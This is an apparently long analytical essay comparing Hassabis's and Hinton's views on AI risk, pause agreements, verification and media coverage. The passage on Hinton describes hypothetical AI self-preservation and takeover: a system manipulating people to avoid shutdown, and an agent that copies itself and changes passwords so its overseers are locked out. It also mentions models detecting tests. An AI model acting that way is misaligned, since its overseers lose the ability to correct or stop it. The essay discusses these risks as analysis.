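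Google has accepted commitments on testing and oversight, but it does not appear to have made any that would limit how fast it trains new models. Two weeks after Hassabis's post, Pichai signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the heads of other AI companies. According to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence*, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in outside auditors and put a board committee in charge. The signatories later agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

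Google DeepMind has also worked on ways for outsiders to trust test results. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial of evaluations inside cryptographically secure environments. This could make a future agreement easier to check, but it doesn't commit Google DeepMind to entering one.

Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Google, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that signatories promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down their systems when things go badly wrong. The shutdown promise is closer to a pause than anything in the White House accord, but nobody has yet settled how to enforce it.

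Hassabis's July proposal prompted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss a standards body of their own, according to CNN's sources. The three hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A Chinese summary of that report, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, explains why they left the government out. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled when Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

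The planned body would support outside testing, write rules for reporting accidents and accredit auditors. The summary does not list slowing development among the body's tasks. A private body might also struggle to coordinate a slowdown legally, since competitors can break competition law by agreeing to hold back their products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. That charge would have been easier to rebut under Hassabis's original version, which included federal oversight.

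In Dublin that autumn he said the world would eventually need an international standards body. He wanted its certification of systems to be "proportionate with the risks" and able to change quickly, and he warned against stifling innovation. The Indian Express's *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026) does not report him mentioning a slowdown.

### Two labs deciding whether to pause

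Hassabis's condition makes sense only under certain assumptions about what each lab wants. The table gives invented scores for two labs under two sets of assumptions. A higher score is better for the lab.

| What happens | Score in case A | Score in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs pause | 3 | 4 |
| This lab races, the other pauses | 4 | 3 |
| This lab pauses, the other races | 1 | 1 |
| Both labs race | 2 | 2 |

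In case A, a lab does better by racing whether it expects its rival to pause (4 rather than 3) or to race (2 rather than 1). Each lab therefore races whatever the other promises, and both get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In case B, each lab's best result is a joint pause. Racing is still better than pausing alone, so a lab will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Let r be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing then has the higher average score if

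4r + (1 − r) > 3r + 2(1 − r)

which simplifies to r > ½. Each lab needs to think it more likely than not that the other will pause. A credible mutual promise is enough, because neither lab gains by breaking it. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts.

Hassabis would support a pause if the other labs joined, and he thinks a slower pace would be better for the world. This suggests he would rather pause along with his rivals than get ahead while they pause. But the race to the bottom he warned CBS about resembles a different situation, in which each lab has a reason to cut its safety work whatever its rival does.

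Both descriptions may be accurate, because Hassabis may prefer a joint pause to winning while Google's shareholders prefer winning. A rival has to predict what Google will do, and Google's history with its military pledge would not reassure that rival. Mowshowitz adds that Alex Turner resigned after trying and failing, by his own account, to stop Google from letting the Department of War use its models for almost any purpose.

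Fear of catastrophe can turn case A into case B. A lab that wins the race would suffer along with everyone else if AGI escaped human control. If this danger leads its leaders to lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, pausing becomes the better response to a rival who pauses. So the chance of catastrophe, which Hassabis declines to estimate, affects whether his rivals would keep a promise to pause.

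### What verification would change

In case B, verification provides the trust that a pause needs. If inspectors can show each lab that the other has stopped, r rises above one half and both have good reason to stay stopped. In case A a lab that is certain its rival has paused will still race, so inspection helps only if a lab pays for cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating lab with probability d and it then loses f points. Racing alone is worth 4 − d × f on average, so keeping the agreement is better if

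d × f > 1

If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be more than two points. A government can fine a company or ban its products, but a private club of labs can do little beyond expelling a member. Quick detection also helps, because the honest lab can resume work before the cheater has gained much of a lead.

To check a pause, inspectors would need to know whether a lab had stopped training more capable models. They could learn much of this from its use of data centres, though small experiments with new methods would be easier to hide. Amodei's evaluators would work inside each company, as supervisors do in some banks, and he regards them as the key to verifying any promise about pace.

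The standards body would have to judge whether a model was safe, which is harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make test results informative outside the test setting. A pause could therefore be easier to verify than the certificates Hassabis proposes, even though it would be more demanding for the labs.

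In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the world lacked the technical and political tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. Until the tools exist, any lab can truthfully say that it cannot reliably know whether its rivals have paused.

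### The protest outside DeepMind

Protesters had asked Hassabis for a conditional promise four months before he spoke to Bloomberg. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France, went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office, after a similar protest outside Anthropic's office. Denys Sheremet, 25, also refused food outside DeepMind. Trazzi had to stop on medical advice, according to Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind*.

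In an open letter, Trazzi asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major companies "in the West and China" did the same. He did not expect work to stop the next day, and Dazed's *Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet protest Google DeepMind* calls the statement a first step towards coordinating a later halt. Trazzi made a smaller request in comments to a reporter, asking Hassabis to say that he would not release any more frontier models if the others stopped too. A lab can develop a model without releasing it. DeepMind did not immediately respond to the reporter's request for comment, according to Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025).

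When Chang asked Hassabis at Davos whether he would advocate a pause, he answered, "I think so." That came close to what Trazzi wanted, but the protesters wanted him to say that DeepMind would pause.

AI safety campaigners applauded the Davos answer online. Wright thought it "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon. A lab that intended to race could give the same answer, confident that it would never have to slow down. Each additional party whose agreement is required makes a slowdown less likely. If ten companies and governments must all agree, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

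Trazzi replied that if enough leaders said it publicly, "you get global coordination around a pause". In case B he is right. If two labs each announce that they will stop when the other does, they have the basis for an agreement, and neither has had to stop first. In case A the announcements would not stop the race by themselves. They could still help a government that wanted to bind everyone, because a company that has publicly asked for a joint pause will find it awkward to lobby against a law that imposes one.

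Public support for a slower pace spread during 2026, and by mid-September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis had all backed one. But Huang called the warnings irresponsible, and neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Paris call. Hassabis's condition is still unmet, so Google's continued AI development doesn't break any promise he made.

Hassabis could strengthen his promise without asking Google to pause alone. If he named the companies whose agreement would be enough, or the test result that should trigger a slowdown, people could hold him to it. He could also press Google to let evaluators in, as Anthropic has promised to do, without waiting to see whether every rival will follow.

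## Hinton's case, and what leaving Google changes

Scott Pelley's interview with Hinton aired on *60 Minutes* on 8 October 2023, five months after Hinton left Google and a year and a half before the segment in which Hassabis discussed the dangers of AGI. Hinton said that AI might take over from humanity and that he knew of no sure way to prevent it. He has since become more specific about how that could happen and what governments should do.

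### The argument of October 2023

In the transcript in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Hinton began with what chatbots could already do. He agreed with sceptics that chatbots only predicted the next word, but said that nobody could do that really accurately without understanding the sentences. To show this, he typed a riddle into OpenAI's GPT-4. The rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, yellow paint faded to white within a year, and he wanted every room white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade. The answer also included a warning that fresh white paint in the yellow rooms might end up the wrong shade, which he had not thought of.

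GPT-4's answer to one riddle is fair evidence that it could combine a few facts into a plan, but not that it could do so reliably. Hinton thought that in five years, by autumn 2028, AI "may well be able to reason better than us".

Hinton also compared chatbots with the brain. The biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections against the brain's 100 trillion, yet they knew far more than any person, which suggested to him that they had a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. His comparison leaves out that a chatbot is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It may therefore store knowledge more compactly than a brain and still learn less from each page.

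Hinton traced the danger to how developers build these systems. They design a learning algorithm, a step he likened to designing the principle of evolution. The algorithm then builds a complicated network from data, and nobody knows exactly how it works. He worried that such a system might escape control by writing code to modify itself. When Pelley asked why people could not simply turn it off, Hinton said that it would be able to manipulate them because it would have learned from every novel and all of Machiavelli.

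Persuasion needs a listener, so it would be harder for an AI system to use it to prevent an automatic shutdown than one that an engineer has to trigger. But a company that earns billions from the system already has reasons to keep it running, so the system might not need to be very persuasive.

Hinton told Pelley he could see no path that "guarantees safety". His argument depends on a further claim, that people usually get something totally new wrong the first time and must not do so with AI. People fly without a guarantee of safety, but engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes. If AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance," he told The Guardian three years later, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

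Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about chatbots, annotated the broadcast line by line in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* and concluded that Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what was at stake. Both judgements can be true, because a system could be dangerous without understanding language as people do.

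### Why an AI system would seek control

Pelley also asked why AI systems would want to take over. Hinton said only that it was "not clear we can stop them ever wanting to".

By September 2026, Hinton was saying that even without a bad actor, an AI system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", according to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. A subgoal is a step towards some other goal. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its website online at all times. The agent might copy itself to a spare computer in case the first one fails, and change the passwords because an engineer who can log in could take the site down by mistake. Both steps help with the task, but together they lock out the people in charge.

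This account is stronger than a story about resentful machines because it requires neither malice nor consciousness. But it is incomplete, because although control would be useful for almost any goal, a system will seek it only if training has led it to plan that far ahead and has not made obedience one of its aims. Hinton thinks developers are heading in that direction. He told Ma's readers that the systems' main aim is now to achieve whatever goal people give them, not human well-being.

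Hinton's remedy is to make AI systems care about people. In his December 2024 interview with Nobel Prize Outreach, he said that a baby controlling its mother was the only good example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A year later he argued that maternal instincts were the key to preventing a takeover (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). Evolution took countless generations to produce those instincts, and many offspring died along the way, whereas developers, by Hinton's own account, may get only one attempt.

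Like Hassabis, Hinton compares training an AI system to raising a child. He told Nobel Prize Outreach that people's main means of control is demonstrating good behaviour, and complained that developers train chatbots on everything they can get, including the diaries of serial killers. But he doubts that good examples will be enough, and wants much more research on whether people can stay in control.

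### The banquet speech and the 2026 interviews

Hinton's *Banquet speech* (2024), given at the Nobel banquet in Stockholm on 10 December 2024, was mostly about harms that were already happening or close. He listed divisive echo chambers, phishing and mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, then new viruses and weapons that choose whom to kill. He also warned of digital beings more intelligent than people and said, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control."

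In the speech, Hinton also made a charge against companies that was not in the 2023 broadcast. He said there was now evidence that if companies "motivated by short-term profits" created such beings, human safety would not be their top priority, but he did not say what the evidence was. He had opened by praising both the chemistry and physics committees for recognising progress in AI, so he honoured Hassabis's work in the same short speech that he used to criticise the kind of company that funded it.

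Hinton often compares AI companies with older industries. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* describes a talk in which he likened their resistance to regulation to that of oil companies. In October 2026, after President Trump had said that the AI industry could police itself, Hinton asked whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on cigarette packets. The tobacco comparison works for self-regulation but less well for candour, because tobacco companies spent decades denying that smoking caused cancer, whereas Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a public warning about extinction.

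Hinton's most recent broadcast interview was with Channel 4 News in November 2026. When Siobhan Kennedy asked him whether AI might really exterminate mankind, he said, "I think there is a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not making nearly enough effort to work out how to "share the planet" with such a system.

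Hinton compared the break-in at Hugging Face to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and said that AI's Chernobyl was still to come, 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reports. According to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*, he meant a temporary blackout of financial or power systems, which he expected by the end of 2027 and thought people would recover from. He told The Guardian in the same interview that he was not a "doomer" and that "my gut is that we're still in control".

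### Whether Hinton wants a halt

In 2023 Hinton told Pelley that AI was already comparable with radiologists at reading medical images, and that in health care it was "almost entirely gonna do good". He did not ask anyone to stop developing AI, but he wanted researchers to run experiments to understand it, governments to regulate it and a world treaty to ban military robots.

In his narration, Pelley says that Hinton had "no regrets" because of AI's potential for good. The wording is the programme's, and CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence* also paraphrases Hinton rather than quoting him. Five months earlier, Hinton had told The New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself by thinking that somebody else would have done it. In December 2025 he told Zhao that without him AI might have arrived "a week or two" later, so he did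 not feel very guilty. Hinton uses this reasoning to excuse past work, but Hassabis needs a version of it to justify continuing his.

By November 2026 Hinton was less sure that the work had been worthwhile. He told The Guardian, "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it," according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. NDTV left out the "might" and reported this as his settled opinion.

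Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. He and Bengio signed a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, published in October 2025. It asked for the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Hassabis was not among the signatories announced at the launch.

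Hinton has not asked for a halt to AI as a whole. On the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* in October 2026, he said that AI would not stop, and that people should not refuse to use it, because it was too valuable in science, medicine and education. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) adds that he thought governments might have only a year or two to prepare. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists the same month in calling for a global body to contain AI.

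He sounded stricter on CNN, where, according to Tom's Guide, he called it "foolish to keep developing these things" before people understood how to live with them. He probably meant superintelligence rather than today's chatbots, since he had just been talking about things smarter than people. On Channel 4 he wanted companies to slow the race and to stop short of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, until strict rules were in place. Kennedy's article puts "Slow it down, fast" in quotation marks, but the phrase is her summary of his position.

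### The two men claim by claim

| Question | Hinton | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI take control? | Yes, and there is a "significant chance" that it would wipe people out | Yes, but he will not say how likely it is beyond "non-zero" |
| Can people make it safe? | Perhaps, with a very big effort; no path guarantees it | Yes, "given enough time and effort" |
| What are the benefits? | Very large in medicine and science, though the rich may take most of the gains | Cures for most diseases and radical abundance |
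| How should governments regulate it? | Companies must prove to an independent authority that a model does more good than harm | An industry-funded body tests frontier models for up to 30 days before release |
| Should developers go on? | Not to superintelligence until people know how to live with it | Yes, though more slowly if rivals and governments agree |

Hassabis and Hinton agree most about the benefits. According to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton too now speaks of "radical abundance", but he also raises the possibility of mass unemployment and a broken society.

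Hinton and Hassabis also agree that nobody has faced anything like this before. Hassabis said at Davos that people would be in "uncharted" territory once AGI arrived, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Hinton concludes from this that people will probably make mistakes, while Hassabis concludes that the future is "still unwritten", a phrase the Stanford Graduate School of Business podcast attributes to him. Both can be right, since people may have a real choice about the future and still make mistakes.

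Hassabis and Hinton disagree about regulation more than they appear to, because they put the burden of proof on different parties. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body has to find a danger in the model. If it finds nothing within thirty days, the developer can release the model. Hinton wants a system like the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) for medicines, in which the company has to supply the evidence and an inconclusive result keeps the product off the market. He cites thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as an example of letting companies release products first and suing them afterwards.

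Hinton's standard would be very hard to meet for rare disasters. Suppose a model causes serious harm with probability p each time it does a certain job, and the company runs n independent tests without a failure. The company can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show that the risk of a serious failure is under one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 tests without one. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate of one in 10,000 still allows a hundred failures a day. The tests must also resemble real use. Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach that bias is easier to measure in an AI system than in a person, because people behave differently when they know they are being measured. That advantage disappears if a model can detect a test.

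Applied strictly, Hinton's rule could therefore work as a halt for the most capable systems, even though he says that AI will not stop.

### What leaving Google changes

In May 2023 Hinton told the BBC that the good things he had to say about Google would be more credible if he did not work there.

Leaving Google has let Hinton speak more freely. In November 2026 he said that Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman understood the risks and did not care, because "they'd rather have the money". He has also called Trump a "corrupt, senile felon". A serving head of a frontier lab could not easily say that, especially Hassabis, who was asking Trump's administration to set up a standards body. Hinton's bluntness is not evidence that his criticism is accurate, however.

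Hinton lost some knowledge by leaving Google. He has not worked inside a frontier lab since before the current generation of models, and outsiders learn about unreleased models only when a company or an evaluator publishes something. This matters little for the argument that less intelligent beings seldom control more intelligent ones, which does not depend on Google's test results. It matters more for the claim that companies neglect safety, because anyone making it should know what the companies' safety teams do, and Hinton now has to judge that mostly from outside.

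Hassabis has the opposite advantage, that of an insider. He told TIME that control might be proving a little easier than pessimists had feared. An insider is best placed to judge such a claim, but he gave no example, so readers had to take it on trust from a man whose company benefits if they believe it.

Hinton has kept his access to politicians since leaving Google. He addressed a briefing for senators at the Capitol in September 2026, and told the *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* host that it had made him slightly more optimistic, although the senators who came were those who already worried about AI. He also still does some research. Huxiu describes him discussing a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed and ran the experiments in minutes instead of the week they would once have taken.

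Hinton still had a personal stake in the debate after he retired. In a Channel 4 documentary that also features Hassabis, according to TechRadar's *How to watch AI* (2026), Hinton says that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it. Because he is known worldwide for his warning, he would find it awkward to announce that the danger had passed. His forecasts can also be wrong without any such motive. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

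People are generally most believable when what they say goes against their role. Hinton did this, for example, when he said that people are still in control and when he praised AI in medicine, as did Hassabis when he said the world would be better off if AGI took longer. Hassabis's assurance that people will solve the problem deserves more checking, because Google needs it to be true.

### A warning from someone who sells the product

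Courts in several countries give extra weight to a statement against interest, one so damaging to the speaker that he is unlikely to have made it unless he believed it. An AI developer's warning about his own product looks like such a statement, because it invites regulation and alarms customers, and lawyers can quote it if the product hurts anyone.

The opposite reading is that the warning is advertising. A company that says its product might overpower humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may hear only the second claim. Strict rules might even help a large company, since small rivals would struggle to pay for the required tests.

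Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 shows that a warning may do a company little harm. Its chief executive, Amodei, had spoken publicly of AI-assisted bioweapons and human extinction, and the company had yet to make a net profit, but Kennedy wrote that investors "piled in anyway". The investor Paul Kedrosky told her that people saw a chance to make money "while at the same time being very nervous". His account doesn't suggest that the warnings were a sales technique, since investors bought despite their fear. But a warning is weaker evidence of sincerity when it does the company no harm.

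Invented figures show how much weaker. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a certain chief executive really believes AI could be catastrophic. Executives who believe it warn the public 60% of the time, and those who do not believe it do so 10% of the time. If this one gives a warning, the chance that he believes it becomes

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

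If warnings are good for business, more people who don't believe them will give them. If the share of nonbelievers who warn rises from 10% to 40%, the probability that someone giving a warning believes it falls to 39%, barely above the listener's starting estimate.

The best way to tell the two readings apart is to look for warnings that had no marketing value or went against the speaker's interests. An advertiser would describe vast and distant powers and favour rules that mainly burden competitors. Someone who was truly afraid would also mention dull faults in the current product, raise the risks in private, and sometimes delay a release or lose a sale over them.

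By this test Hassabis is probably sincere. When he sold DeepMind in 2014, he bargained for a ban on military use and a committee to oversee AGI. Few people had heard of the company then, and such terms could only make it harder to sell. He was warning about careless colleagues in November 2022, before the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT. The later evidence is more mixed, since he defended Google when it dropped the military ban and his lab published the safety report on a major model late.

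People who leave AI companies are useful witnesses to whether their former colleagues sincerely believe the risks they describe. *We have started losing control of AI* (Lovely, 2026) quotes a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He no longer had a product to promote, and he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so he is more credible on this point than an executive. His statement is evidence of what his colleagues believe, but they could all be mistaken.

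### What Hinton has said about Hassabis

Reports differ on the wording of Hinton's best-known comment on Hassabis, made on the *One Decision* podcast in July 2025. The quotation in BestMediaInfo's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton raises alarm on tech giants downplaying AI risks* starts "People like Demis, for example", which makes Hassabis one of a group. The article's summary calls him a "rare industry leader", which is more flattering than the quotation. The reports agree that Hinton said Hassabis understands the risks and wants to do something about them.

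Hinton says that Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman also understand the risks, so his 2025 remark compliments Hassabis mainly for wanting to act on them. Hinton did not include Hassabis when he attacked those three in November 2026, just before a screening of the documentary in which he and Hassabis both appear. The omission is consistent with the 2025 remark but does not amount to an endorsement.

Hinton's good opinion of Hassabis has some value as evidence because Hinton freely criticises other AI leaders. But the two men worked for the same company for years, and Hinton was judging Hassabis's motives. He did not say that Google was acting safely or that Hassabis was right to continue.

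Hinton came closer to that question on Channel 4, when discussing Anthropic. He asked whether one should join a company that worries more about safety than its rivals, "in the hope they get there first", or try to slow everything down. He thought it good that Anthropic was at least warning people, but he was not convinced that it should press on in case China got there first. The same doubt applies to Hassabis's argument for staying in the race.

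### Bengio, who had no lab to leave

Yoshua Bengio shares most of Hinton's fears but, unlike Hinton, did not resign from a job. He was a university professor when he signed the call for a pause in March 2023, so he had no frontier lab's revenue to protect, and nobody can explain his warning as advertising for a company's chatbot. He also had less to lose by signing than Hassabis would have had, and no inside knowledge of the models he wanted to pause.

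In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to develop what he calls "Scientist AI". The system would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without having goals of its own. Developers could use it to check an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that chance was too high.

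Hinton and Bengio answer the problem of subgoals differently. Hinton hopes to give AI systems a goal that includes human welfare, while Bengio wants the most trusted system to have no goals from which it could derive subgoals. That system would still have to estimate harm correctly, including harm that a smarter agent was trying to hide. LawZero also gives Bengio a stake in one solution, and he needs donors who think the danger is serious.

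Yoshua Bengio's case shows that someone can fear AI without having left or run a frontier lab. His view is not fully independent support for Hinton's, because the two have been close colleagues for decades and rely on many of the same arguments. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, knows the same science and thinks the fears are greatly exaggerated.

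## How interviewers treated the two men

Scott Pelley interviewed both men for *60 Minutes*, Hinton in October 2023 and Hassabis in April 2025. The segments are nearly the same length on YouTube, at 13 minutes 12 seconds and 14 minutes one second. Comparing them might show whether broadcasters are gentler with a man who runs an AI lab than with one who has left.

### What to count

CBS framed each man through the opening words, closing words and titles of his segment. Pelley contributed through his first question, the number and share of his questions about danger, his follow-ups, and any questions about the guest's own responsibility. Who brought up danger and what the programme demonstrated on screen also matter.

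For this count, a question is anything Pelley says to his guest on screen that invites an answer, even a statement or a single word. A question is about danger if it concerns harm, safety or loss of control, and about responsibility if Pelley asks the guest to account for his own or his employer's actions. A follow-up is a question that would make no sense without the previous answer.

### The questions to Hinton

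By these rules, Pelley asks Hinton 21 questions in the transcript that CBS News published with a repeat of the segment in 2024.

| Subject | What Pelley asked | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Whether humanity knows what it is doing | 1 |
| AI minds | Whether AI systems understand, are intelligent, have experiences, are conscious and will be conscious; "Yes?"; whether people will be the second most intelligent beings; whether AI learns better than people; whether GPT-4 understands; what to expect in five years | 10 |
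| How AI works | How people can fail to understand something they designed | 1 |
| Danger | What happens if systems write and run their own code; why not turn them off; what the risks are; what path ensures safety; why people can't afford a mistake; whether AI might take over from humanity; why it would want to | 7 |
| Hinton himself | When he realised he was right about neural networks; whether he felt as a child that his father knew beetles better than people | 2 |

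Seven of the 21 questions, or 33%, were about danger. The count rises to eight (38%) if the opening question is included, and to nine (43%) if the question about the second most intelligent beings is also included. Leaving out the bare "Yes?" reduces the total to 20 and makes the original seven 35%.

Pelley asked more questions about whether machines have minds than about whether they are dangerous on all of these counts except the widest, which gives nine of each. The questions about danger also came late. The timed captions of the original broadcast, in 60 Minutes' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*, show that after the opening question Pelley did not ask about danger until five minutes and 23 seconds in. He asked two such questions within half a minute, and then the programme turned to Hinton's family. The other five came in the last four minutes, after the riddle about painting a house.

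Seven of the 21 questions were follow-ups, and three of those were about danger. When Hinton said that people could not afford to get AI wrong, Pelley asked why, then whether Hinton meant that AI could take over from humanity, then why it would want to. The questioning was persistent, but it mostly helped Hinton state his case.

Pelley challenged Hinton only twice. He said people ought to know how these systems work because they designed them, and he asked what Hinton would say to someone who suggested just turning a malevolent system off. Hinton had a ready answer to both. Pelley didn't cite any contrary facts or name anyone who disagreed with Hinton in either challenge.

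Pelley did not ask Hinton to account for his own work in any of the 21 questions, although he gave Hinton a great deal of responsibility for it in his narration. He said viewers had Hinton to thank whether AI saved the world or ended it. He also likened Hinton to Robert Oppenheimer, who he said had invented the atomic bomb and then campaigned against the hydrogen bomb.

The narration also reported that Hinton had no regrets, so Pelley may well have asked him about regrets in a part of the interview that CBS cut. The University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* says that Hinton told Pelley about his decision that year to sound the alarm, but the transcript contains no such exchange. Unless the university summarised loosely, Pelley asked more about Hinton's own choices than viewers heard.

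### The questions to Hassabis

News accounts quote or paraphrase five of Pelley's questions to Hassabis. Pelley began by recalling that they had sat in the same room two years earlier, and said, "I wonder if AI is moving faster today than you imagined," according to Daily SumUp. 9to5Google reports that he asked what AGI would look like in 2030, whether DeepMind was working on a self-aware system and whether self-awareness was a goal for Hassabis. He also asked whether AI could end all disease, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* (2025).

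None of these five questions is about danger, but nobody can calculate from them the share of Pelley's questions that were, because each writer picked the ones that suited his own story. 9to5Google covers Google's products, and ETV Bharat was writing about medicine. Hassabis did talk about danger in the segment, but the CBS News article gives his views without Pelley's questions, so Pelley may have asked about each danger or Hassabis may have raised it himself.

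| Measure | Hinton, October 2023 | Hassabis, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | AI might "save the world or end it" | Hassabis celebrated his Nobel Prize by playing poker |
| First question | Does humanity know what it is doing? | Is AI moving faster than he imagined? |
| Questions about danger | 7 of 21, or 8 with the opening one | None of the five quoted; no share |
| Who raised danger | Pelley, in his introduction | Unclear, but not Pelley's introduction |
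| Follow-ups | 7, of which 3 were about danger | Unclear |
| Demonstrations | GPT-4, Google's robots, Google's chatbot | Google's assistant, smart glasses and robots |
| Questions about his own responsibility | None | None of the five, though one was about his goals |
| Closing words | "And we just don't know" | A call for great new philosophers |
| CBS titles that mention danger | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

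The interviews differ most in their openings. Before Hinton spoke, Pelley told viewers that machines might take over, and the first word they heard from Hinton was "No." Hassabis spoke before Pelley had asked him anything on air and before anyone had mentioned a risk. He said he had always wanted to understand the world and was building "the ultimate tool for advancing human knowledge".

Pelley introduced Hassabis as "a genius who may hold the cards of our future". The phrase continues the joke about poker, but it also implies, awkwardly, that one company's chief executive has enormous power over everyone else. Pelley could have asked who gave Hassabis that power, but none of the five questions was about this.

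Pelley asked the two men some similar questions. In 2023 he asked Hinton whether AI systems were conscious and whether they would become so, and in 2025 he asked Hassabis two questions about self-awareness. With both men, he seems to have been at least as curious about machine minds as about danger. Asking Hassabis whether self-awareness was one of his goals was more personal than most of the questions to Hinton, because it concerned what Hassabis was trying to build.

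The endings were also fairly similar. Hinton's last words were about uncertainty. The segment with Hassabis ended with his wish for philosophers who could work out the implications of AI, according to VentureBeat's *Watch Google DeepMind CEO and AI Nobel winner Demis Hassabis* (2025).

### Titles and demonstrations

CBS's titles for the two men are easier to compare than the interview questions. It headed the Hinton transcript "the promise, risks of advanced AI", and the title of an accompanying CBS News article includes "risks and promise". CBS News titled a clip *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly*, and only the YouTube title did not mention danger.

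CBS made Hinton's warning prominent but softened it by adding a condition to the clip's title. The title suggests that responsible development would be enough to ensure safety, whereas Hinton had told Pelley that he could see no path that guaranteed it.

None of four titles for the segment with Hassabis mentions danger. The transcript's title was about the prospect of an end to disease and "radical abundance", and the other three were about Hassabis or DeepMind explaining what was next. The podcast listing for the whole episode, 60 Minutes' *04/20/2025* (2025), also covers a report on bird flu, and its description of that report mentions experts who feared a pandemic and criticised two American administrations. Its description of the Hassabis segment introduces him as a pioneer who is "shaping the future of humanity" and includes no warning from him or anyone else.

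However, the titles are weak evidence of how hard Pelley pressed each man. Web editors often write them and choose what they think people will click on. The titles show what CBS thought was interesting about the two men, which may have little to do with how Pelley questioned them.

Hinton's segment also included demonstrations, showing Google's football-playing robots and a story by its chatbot Bard, both from CBS's visit to the company that spring. According to the captions, the two scenes together lasted a little over a minute, about as long as the passage on Hinton's family. Pelley said Bard's story had left him speechless, so the segment gave Google's products good publicity even though Hinton had left the company.

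In the segment with Hassabis, Google's assistant Astra talked about paintings and responded when asked whether it was getting bored. The segment also included a test of an Astra prototype in a pair of glasses. Pelley showed viewers impressive machines in both segments. A clever chatbot supports Hassabis's hopes for science and Hinton's fear of a more intelligent rival equally well, so counting the demonstrations cannot establish which man the programme favoured.

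### Marcus's complaint

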